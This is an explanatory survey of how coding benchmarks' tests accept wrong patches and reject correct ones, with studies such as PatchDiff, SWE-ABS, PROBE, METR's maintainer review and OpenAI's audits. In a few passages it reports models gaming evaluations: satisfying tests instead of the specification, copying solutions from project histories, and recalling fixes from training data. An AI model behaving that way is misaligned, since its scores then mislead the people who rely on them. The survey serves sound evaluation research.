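Two of the missed mutants show what coverage leaves out. One makes a code-search tool ignore the second file when it is given several. Sol tested the search command with only one file at a time, so it never triggered the error. The other mutant affects completion scripts, which help a command line finish what a user types. When asked for a script for the Elvish shell, it produces one for a different shell, Zsh. Opus triggered this error by requesting the Elvish script, but its test didn't detect it because it checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands.

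The value of a mutation score depends on the mutants, and Egashira and colleagues point out that theirs may not resemble faults in real software. Looking for mutants that only one test can kill can also produce artificial ones. To show this, they had the agent make some mutants without telling it to change the program's general logic. One of these was faulty only for the exact three domain names in the reference test, so a good test of the same requirement with other names would have missed it. For the benchmark, they told the agent to change the general logic and removed mutants tied to specific inputs.

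Planted errors can also improve a benchmark's own checks. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,006 contest problems with formal specifications, which state in logic what a correct output must satisfy. Its generated tests cover 99.60% of the lines in the reference programs, but they could not reveal a specification that is too loose, because such a specification still accepts every correct output.

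Xie and colleagues therefore produced wrong outputs by running mutants and flawed programs written by a language model, and by altering correct outputs directly. They could run 85% of the specifications' output conditions automatically, and found 60 that accepted a wrong output, although human experts had already reviewed them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent, but its specification accepted −9 and −8.

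## Wrong programs that pass, and the tests added to catch them

Coverage and mutation scores can show that a benchmark's tests are weak, but not how many wrong programs those tests have accepted. To count these false accepts, researchers need a stricter check. They can run more tests on the accepted programs, compare each program's behavior with the reference solution's, or ask people to read the code.

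Extra tests find only the errors they trigger, so they give a minimum count of wrong programs, provided the tests don't reject correct ones. Comparing programs with the reference solution finds differences, some of which are harmless. People can judge whether a difference matters, but they can review only small samples, and they sometimes disagree.

Most studies report what share of the accepted candidates are wrong. This share depends on the model as well as the tests. In the first section's illustration, the tests accept 10% of wrong candidates and reject 20% of correct ones. If a weak model is right 10% of the time, the tests accept 17 of every 100 candidates, and 9 of those 17 are wrong (53%). If a strong model is right 90% of the time, they accept 73, and only 1 is wrong (about 1%). Figures for different models are therefore hard to compare, even on the same benchmark.

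### Early measurements on short problems

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's system for solving programming contest problems. For each dataset below, the researchers counted false accepts by picking 50 problems that one of their models had solved and reading one accepted solution to each. CodeContests is their own dataset, with evaluation problems from the contest site Codeforces.

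| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

Codeforces doesn't show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, so the researchers could not collect them. They made new tests by mutating the inputs they had: flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers, and swapping or changing characters in text. They then ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. Requiring agreement protects against a mistake in any one solution, and probably also removes most inputs that break the problem's rules, since the solutions are likely to disagree on those.

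The researchers also removed problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all expected the same output. Otherwise a program that always printed "YES" might pass every test for a yes-or-no problem. They report only the combined effect of the new tests and the filter, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall from 62% to 4%.

The 4% is two solutions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Making many attempts also raises all these rates. The model made 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, and a problem counted as solved if even one wrong program passed its tests.

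In the final version, another 42% of the solutions were correct but too slow for the contest. The new tests may not have caught them because changing a short input usually produces another short input.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval's tests with a system called EvalPlus, which compared each candidate's output with that of a reference solution they had rewritten and checked. They could not rely on agreement among 30 solutions because HumanEval has only one reference solution per problem.

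To get inputs, they showed ChatGPT the original reference solution and some existing inputs, and asked for difficult or unusual ones. This gave about 30 inputs per problem. A program then made up to a thousand more by changing these according to their type. It added or subtracted 1 from a number, removed or repeated part of a text, and removed, repeated or replaced items in a list. It could also reuse values from elsewhere in the inputs. For `common`, the function from problem 58, one such change could be:

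```
common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])    # existing input
common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 8])    # the 8 from the first list replaces the 2
```

ChatGPT's wrong answer to this problem passes on the first line but returns `[8, 3]` instead of `[3, 8]` on the second. ChatGPT was too slow and expensive to write every input, so the program varied the valid inputs it had written.

Automatic changes can also produce invalid inputs, such as a negative length, which a correct candidate may handle differently from the reference. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote conditions such as `assert n > 0` for 83 of the 164 problems and discarded any input that broke them.

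Across 26 models, the new tests lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3% when the models sampled their answers at random, and pass@100 by up to 28.9%. These drops are relative to the original scores. For example, the pass@100 of StableLM, a weak open model, fell from 15.8% to 11.9%, a drop of 3.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of its original score.

The added tests rejected 14% of the GPT-4 answers that HumanEval had accepted. This is well below the 30% that Li, Choi and colleagues found for HumanEval, but GPT-4 was a much stronger model and had one attempt per problem instead of 200.

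Phind-CodeLlama has the more convincing lead of the two open models that overtook ChatGPT with the new tests. It lost 7 previously accepted answers while ChatGPT lost 16, so it went from three answers behind to six ahead. WizardCoder-CodeLlama had been level with ChatGPT and finished two answers ahead, which could easily be chance.

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

Repository patches are harder to check this way because the input may be a database connection or a web request instead of a list of numbers, and general test-writing tools often cannot set these up. Wang and colleagues tried two such tools, Pynguin and CoverUp, on 133 accepted patches from SWE-bench Verified. Pynguin produced tests for 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40, but none of the tests showed a difference between a candidate patch and the gold patch.

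Wang and colleagues' own tool, PatchDiff, searches for such differences directly:

1. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chains of calls that lead from a test to a function the patch changed.
2. In each chain, it takes the first function outside the test files. The developers already test this function directly, so they probably have clear expectations of it. PatchDiff keeps at most ten of these functions, preferring those with the shortest chains.
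3. A language model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches and the related code, and writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 (29.6%) of the 877 accepted patches from the study's three tools. Running all the developers' tests had exposed only 45 of those 260.

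A difference is not yet an error, because the issue may allow both behaviors. Wang and colleagues read 77 of the 260 patches to see which were wrong:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: breaks something that worked before | 11 |
| Wrong: resolves only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: makes an unrelated, harmful change | 3 |
| Wrong: contains a plain coding mistake | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

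One of the wrong patches is for SymPy, the symbolic mathematics library. SymPy should reject points with imaginary coordinates, but when users turned off automatic simplification, it also rejected ordinary points. CodeStory's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off. This fixed the reported problem, but SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test tried to create such a point, which raised an error with the gold patch but not with CodeStory's.

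In one uncertain case, from Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file failed because its canvas could not be saved. CodeStory's patch left the canvas out, so it was missing when the figure was loaded again. With the gold patch, the canvas was still available after loading. The issue did not specify whether the canvas should be available after loading, so the reviewers could not call CodeStory's patch wrong.

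The four correct patches show two other harmless causes. For two of them, the gold patch included a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an invalid input for which the project defines no behavior.

More of the differences came from something extra in the candidate (21 patches) than from something missing (4). Extra changes, such as handling a special case that nobody mentioned, also caused 8 of the 22 definite errors.

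If the 77 patches are typical, about 74 of the 260 (22/77) are wrong. Another 23 accepted patches failed the developers' other tests, though PatchDiff found no difference. That makes about 97 wrong patches out of 877, or 11%. Wang and colleagues estimate that these raise the tools' scores by 6.4 points on average. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The estimate therefore depends most on how reviewers treat unclear requirements.

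### Stricter tests that any candidate can take

PatchDiff writes its tests for one candidate at a time, but a benchmark needs tests that work for every candidate, including those from future models. UTBoost (2025), an early attempt at this, has a language model write extra tests from the issue and the surrounding code. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that UTBoost exposed 345 wrong patches on SWE-bench, but that its tests rejected previously accepted patches in only 10 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

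SWE-ABS, a newer system from some of the same researchers, works in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes tests from the issue, the gold patch and the developer's tests. A program then finds the lines within the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 writes more tests to cover any of those lines that the tests miss.

In the second stage, GPT-5 writes mutants of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant behaves like the gold patch. If a mutant behaves differently but passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it.

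SWE-ABS has two ways to find tests that depend on details of the gold patch. In the first stage, GPT-5 looks for tests that require things like the exact wording of an error message, and rewrites them to check only whether the issue is resolved. In the second stage, if a mutant behaves like the gold patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and lowered the average score by 14.6 points. They rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The coverage step raised the number of affected tasks only from 190 to 198, and the mutants then raised it to 251.

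The automatic checks for over-specific tests missed some. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found tests tied to the gold patch in 53 of them, and corrected or removed those tests. If they had dropped the 53 tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks that needed manual repair.

Harder tasks do not necessarily have stricter tests. The best system solved only 46% of SWE-Bench Pro, but on a sample of 150 of its tasks, SWE-ABS lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

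Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected SWE-bench Verified patches by type of error. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others. Yu and colleagues suggest that one reason for such shallow fixes is that models trained against tests can learn to satisfy the tests instead of the specification.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from mutants of the gold patch, but first uses them to measure how weak the existing tests are. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), its system, PROBE, found at least one mutant that passed all the original tests. Its 32 mechanical rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, produced surviving mutants in only 50 tasks, while GPT-5 mini produced them in 380. The 77% measures weak tests rather than false accepts, because no agent submitted these mutants as patches.

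In a sample of 77 tasks with surviving mutants, the mutants survived most often (56% of the tasks) because the tests tried too few inputs. In 17%, the tests used the right input but checked too little of the result. For example, a Django test for splitting a list into pages converted each page to a plain list before checking it, so the test could pass even if the code didn't return proper page objects, which other code may rely on.

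PROBE keeps a new test only if it passes with the gold patch and rejects at least one surviving mutant. To remove tests tied to one implementation, it also rewrites the gold patch without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and drops any test that fails on a rewritten version. A language model then looks for tests that still depend on the implementation. Together, these checks reduced 1,316 tests to 1,014, covering 211 tasks.

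The rewritten versions can expose only tests that depend on how the code is written, because they keep all of the gold patch's behavior, including details that aren't in the issue. Suppose the gold patch makes the bank account program reject a negative withdrawal with the message "amount must be positive". A test that requires those exact words will pass on every rewritten version but reject a candidate whose message is "invalid amount". PROBE relies on the language model to catch such a test.

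Li, Xu and colleagues ran their tests on the accepted patches of ten leading systems, which rejected 329 patches and lowered scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. They also reran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini, and its tests rejected 129 patches. Only 14 patches failed both sets, so there may be many more errors that neither found.

Five of the ten systems also appear among the top results that Yu and colleagues report in detail. The table shows their percentage scores under each set of tests.

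| System | Original tests | With UTBoost (rerun) | With PROBE | With SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

PROBE and SWE-ABS rank four of the five in the same order, but TRAE stays first with PROBE's tests and drops to third with SWE-ABS's.

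Of TRAE's patches, 394 passed the original tests and 106 failed. Of the 394 that passed, 32 fail PROBE's tests and 83 fail SWE-ABS's. If every patch that failed was wrong, the original tests passed at least 23% of TRAE's wrong patches by PROBE's count (32/(32 + 106)) and at least 44% by SWE-ABS's (83/(83 + 106)). Both rates are well above the 10% in the first section's illustration.

SWE-ABS may be finding more real errors than PROBE, or it may be rejecting more acceptable patches, and the manual checks do not settle which. Li, Xu and colleagues read 66 of the patches that PROBE rejected and found at most one doubtful case, whereas Wang and colleagues could not decide on two thirds of the patches they checked. This is partly because PatchDiff flags any difference, while PROBE's tests are meant to check what the issue requires.

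But people can disagree about what an issue requires, as one of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. One Django issue was a request for a new way of passing the password to PostgreSQL, a database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches leave out this step, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number, and SWE-ABS counts all 25 as wrong. A reviewer might disagree, because passwords are normally text and the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numbers.

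PatchDiff's 29.6% is the share of accepted patches that behave differently from the gold patch, but later work by Li, Xu and colleagues misquotes it as the share that are incorrect.

### Asking the maintainers

A project's maintainers know what it needs, so they can judge a patch without a complete written specification. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers judge patches on SWE-bench Verified. METR (2025) had already suggested that automatic scoring may overstate how useful coding agents are, after its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 larger tasks.

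For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main analysis covers patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers knew these patches had passed, but METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

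The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged every one. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing patches. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainer review than under SWE-bench's tests.

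This does not mean that half of the accepted patches were false accepts. For each rejection, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue correctly, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch causes a failure elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is too long, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

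The first two are functional failures that better tests could in principle catch. A patch rejected for quality may work perfectly.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its test-passing patches. Many more of Claude Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality, and GPT-5's patches were clearly weaker in quality than those of the Claude models.

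The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer. Developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments, but the models could not, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed the requirements for a patch, marking some as blockers, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch passes only if it meets all the blockers. The other requirements, such as readability, affect only its score.

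Hidden tests check whether the patch works, and a language model judges qualities such as style. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and how large it may be. The patch's own tests must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem. For some tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and error messages in the patch. This should prevent some correct patches from being rejected, but it could let incorrect ones pass if the model changes a test too much.

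Each task's author and Devin try to pass the grader with deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions, to look for false accepts in advance. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. Lu and colleagues report a false accept rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

When Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but 13.4% on the 50 hardest. A candidate that fails a mandatory requirement, called a blocker, scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1, which also combines hidden tests with a list of requirements from the maintainers.

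One task that Lu and colleagues describe shows how far a merge decision can depart from what tests measure. The model had to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly to the error stream. In simplified form, its code did this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line of the warning\n";
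std::cerr << "second line of the warning\n";
```

The patch sends only the first line of each warning through the helper and prints the rest without it. The output is exactly what the maintainer wanted, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had required that the whole message go through the helper, so the patch failed.

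## Correct programs that fail

Proving that a rejected program is right is harder than proving that an accepted one is wrong, which can take only one input. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch may fail a test because the patch is faulty or because the test is unfair. To tell which, someone has to compare the patch with a task description written in ordinary, often vague, language. Most evidence on false rejects therefore comes from experts reading tests one task at a time.

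### Four causes

The first cause is a test that demands a name, value or structure that the task never states. One example is pylint-4551, a task in SWE-bench Verified. Pylint checks Python code, and it comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that tell readers what kind of value a variable holds. For this class, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`:

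```
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The developer's fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue doesn't mention this name. If a candidate does the same work in a function called `read_hint`, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. OpenAI calls tests like these narrow, because they accept only one way of implementing the fix.

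A narrow test can also require a particular value. In django-16667, a form field for dates crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The issue calls only for a fix to the crash, but the test requires the exact result `"0-0-0"`. Aggarwal and Hu note that the field already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A fix that does the same here stops the crash but fails the test.

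The second cause is tests that check behavior the task description never mentions, which OpenAI calls wide tests. In sympy-18199, the function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. It left out zero as a solution for `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, although 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both multiples of 17. The developer fixed this in a pull request that also resolved two other issues. The task description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often added the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

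The third cause is a wrong reference solution. Liu and colleagues found 18 faulty references in HumanEval (11% of its problems). The ten mentioned earlier have wrong logic, five fail on special cases such as an empty list, and three are too slow. One of the ten, the date checker in problem 124, rejects the 31st of every month because a pair of brackets is missing.

A wrong reference solution makes correct programs fail only if a test expects one of its wrong results. HumanEval's own tests didn't include the 31st of a 31-day month, so correct programs could still pass. Liu and colleagues added tests that did include such a date, but they took the expected results from their rewritten reference solutions.

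The fourth cause is a fault in the environment, meaning the machine and software that run the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warns that SWE-bench's environments are sometimes hard to set up reliably, so tests can fail regardless of the candidate's code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 of the 500 tasks for this reason. Typical problems are tests that need network access and projects that don't work with the listed versions of other software. If Epoch AI had kept those tasks and they always failed, no model could have scored above 96.8%.

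Excluding tasks makes scores harder to compare. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500.

Environment faults are the easiest of the four to find, because the reference solution usually fails too. Running that solution doesn't reveal narrow or wide tests, because developers wrote those tests to pass with it.

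### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. There were 138 of them. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI gives the results as percentages of the 138 problems, from which the other columns follow:

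| Main fault | Share of the 138 | Problems | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so they are probably much more common in the sample than in the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, likewise says that the sample helps to explain how grading goes wrong, but not how often.

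If the reviewers were right about all 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The other 362 problems may include more faulty ones, because a model can pass a narrow test if it happens to make the same choice as the developer.

A model can also pass an unfair test by reproducing a detail of the original fix from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests therefore lower scores unevenly, because a model trained on the original fix will have fewer false rejects than an equally capable model that wasn't.

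Three engineers had reviewed each of these problems in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests. The later reviewers had an advantage because they knew which problems a strong model had repeatedly failed, and those were the most likely to be unfair. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro on 8 July 2026, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reported the next day. It covered the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

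- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to the project's code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before seeing the automatic analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall, and it withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

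OpenAI's categories of "broken" tasks include those with misleading descriptions and those whose tests check too little, as well as those whose tests reject correct work. The engineers chose tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

Models also pass many of the broken tasks. OpenAI reports a best score of 80.3% on the public tasks, or about 587 of 731. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes may be false accepts, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

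The mix of faults an audit finds depends on how its tasks are chosen. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, in which the most common fault was overly lenient tests. In one task, users of a forum program should be able to register with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supply one. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such tests, because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed.

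Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure how often SWE-Bench Pro's tests accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes the method. In May 2026, Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

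Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its judge could make mistakes too. The SWE-Bench Pro figures also can't apply to every model across the whole benchmark. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches, even a perfect model would score 76%, below the 80.3% that OpenAI reports.

Other researchers have since repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose builders collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two automatic audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers reviewed the flags. This version repairs 391 tasks and discards 89, leaving 642.

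### Loosening the tests to see what passes

To estimate the number of false rejects without a new expert review, Aggarwal and Hu first used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for overly strict tests. They gave each model only the task description and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the issue is resolved. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no.

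On tasks with known answers, the two models flagged 100 of the 112 that human reviewers had found too strict and 4 of the 94 that appeared to be fine. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). If the error rates on the known tasks also held for SWE-bench Verified, the missed tasks and wrong flags would almost cancel out, and the true share of overly strict tasks would be about 23%. But the known tasks were clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

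The 30 best systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This doesn't prove that the tests were unfair, since the two models might simply have flagged hard tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests and ran them on patches that had previously failed. They used only patches that had failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking anything that worked before. A loosened set of tests also had to meet three conditions:

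1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the original, unfixed code.
2. The gold patch passes.
3. Patches that passed the original tests still pass.

Of 2,186 rejected patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because any test accepts more programs when loosened. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the rejected patches then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

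When the model was allowed to leave the tests for the 79 tasks unchanged, it changed none of them. The same model had been one of the two judges, which weakens this evidence.

Such a repair can loosen a test too much. One repaired test accepts any absolute file path that contains the name pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue gives no reason to allow.

If all 1,331 patches were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. The stricter tests of SWE-ABS, described in the previous section, lowered the average score of 30 leading systems by 14.6 points. One correction raises scores and the other lowers them, and both may be too large, so a system's true score could be higher or lower than its published one.

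### What happens when a benchmark adds tests

An extra test can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass (see the first section). For a fixed set of candidates, adding tests therefore cannot increase false accepts or reduce false rejects. Removing or loosening a test has the opposite effect. A study that reports only how many more programs its new tests reject leaves out how many of those programs were correct.

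Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They were preparing contest problems from AlphaCode's dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for programs that pass tests. Each problem came with human solutions labeled correct or incorrect. A language model wrote programs to generate new inputs, and the researchers took the expected outputs from human solutions that agreed with one another.

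They then ran the human solutions for 257 problems on the original and new tests together. On average, the share of incorrect solutions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%, while the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 99.99% to 89.98%. The 99.99% figure is so high because the researchers had already removed solutions that failed the original tests. The share of incorrect solutions that passed did not rise for any problem. The share of correct solutions that passed fell for 134 problems and rose for two, and Chambon and colleagues attribute the two rises to random variation in running times.

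Not all of the newly rejected solutions were really correct. The researchers examined some problems by hand, from a smaller sample of 50, and found several different causes:

| Problem | Incorrect solutions that passed | "Correct" solutions that passed | Main cause of the new rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.9% → 0% | 100% → 98.3% | Bugs in three solutions labeled correct |
| 20 | 0% → 0% | 100% → 92.7% | Bugs in solutions labeled correct |
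| 97 | 27.6% → 0% | 100% → 48.0% | An input that broke the problem's rules |
| 67 | 5.3% → 0% | 100% → 11.8% | Inputs that took too long to process |

The new tests for problems 97 and 67 caught every incorrect solution but also rejected most of the correct ones. Checking the tests only against incorrect solutions would not reveal this fault.

The formula from the first section shows how this trade affects a benchmark score. Suppose that the averages for the 257 problems applied to a model's programs, and that all the newly rejected "correct" solutions really were correct. The error in the model's score would then be:

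| True share correct | Error with the original tests | Error with the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +6.6 points | −0.3 points |
| 50% | +4.1 points | −4.0 points |
| 90% | +0.8 points | −8.8 points |

The added tests make the score much more accurate for the weakest model and much less accurate for the strongest. The two sets of tests are equally inaccurate when about 51% of a model's programs are correct. Since some of the rejected solutions had bugs, the loss of accuracy for strong models would be smaller than in the table.

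Chambon and colleagues filtered the new tests. They treated a test as suspect if more than 40% of a problem's correct solutions crashed or gave a wrong answer on it, but limited how many tests they would remove from each problem. They then dropped any problem that lost over a quarter of its correct solutions or still accepted more than 5% of the incorrect ones. Along with other checks, this reduced the collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061. Stricter limits would have given cleaner tests but could have removed many of the harder problems, where extra tests are most useful.

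### Ruling out invalid inputs

One way to prevent false rejects is to state which inputs a function must handle. Such a statement is called an input contract, or precondition. Consider a function that calculates an average:

```
def average(numbers):
    assert len(numbers) > 0
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

An `assert` line can state a function's contract, for example that its input list must not be empty. If the task description doesn't mention empty lists, correct programs may handle them differently. A test generator that checks inputs against the contract will discard the empty list, so the grade won't depend on how a program handles it. Liu and colleagues wrote such contracts for HumanEval's problems and suggest also showing them to the model to make the task clearer.

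Contracts matter more as the number of tests grows. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct candidate, HumanEval's original suites, with about ten tests per problem, would reject about 1% of correct candidates. The expanded suites, which average 764 tests per problem, would reject more than half. In practice, unfair tests tend to cluster in a few problems, so the actual rejection rate would probably be lower.

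Tests still need contracts, the rules that define valid input, even when correct solutions agree on the answers. Chambon and colleagues cite a later study, CodeContests+, in which only 67.1% of the mutated tests in AlphaCode's dataset passed a check of the problems' input rules, although 30 correct solutions had agreed on each test. Many programs can give the same answer to an invalid input, and another correct program may still give a different answer or crash.

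An input contract does not help when the dispute is about the output. In the Django date example, an extremely large year is a legitimate input, because the issue is about what happens when a user submits one. Either the description would have to specify what the function should return, or the test would have to accept any sensible result.

### Testing only from the outside

Another remedy is to test a program only through the interface its users see. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 21 projects that a model must translate from one programming language to another. The tests run the finished program from the command line or send it web requests, then check what comes back. They can't import an internal function such as `get_annotation`, so the model can organize the code in any way.

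Li, Ahmed and colleagues convert each project's own tests to this form and remove those that depend on the original implementation, such as tests of debugging features. The remaining 11,616 tests must pass on the original programs. If a version in another language already exists, they run the tests on that too. One such version is gojq, an independent Go version of jq, a data-processing tool written in C.

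The model also receives the complete original program, with instructions to reproduce its behavior and output. It can therefore look up the exact wording of an error message instead of guessing. Wide tests are also unlikely, since the original program shows all the behavior that the tests could check.

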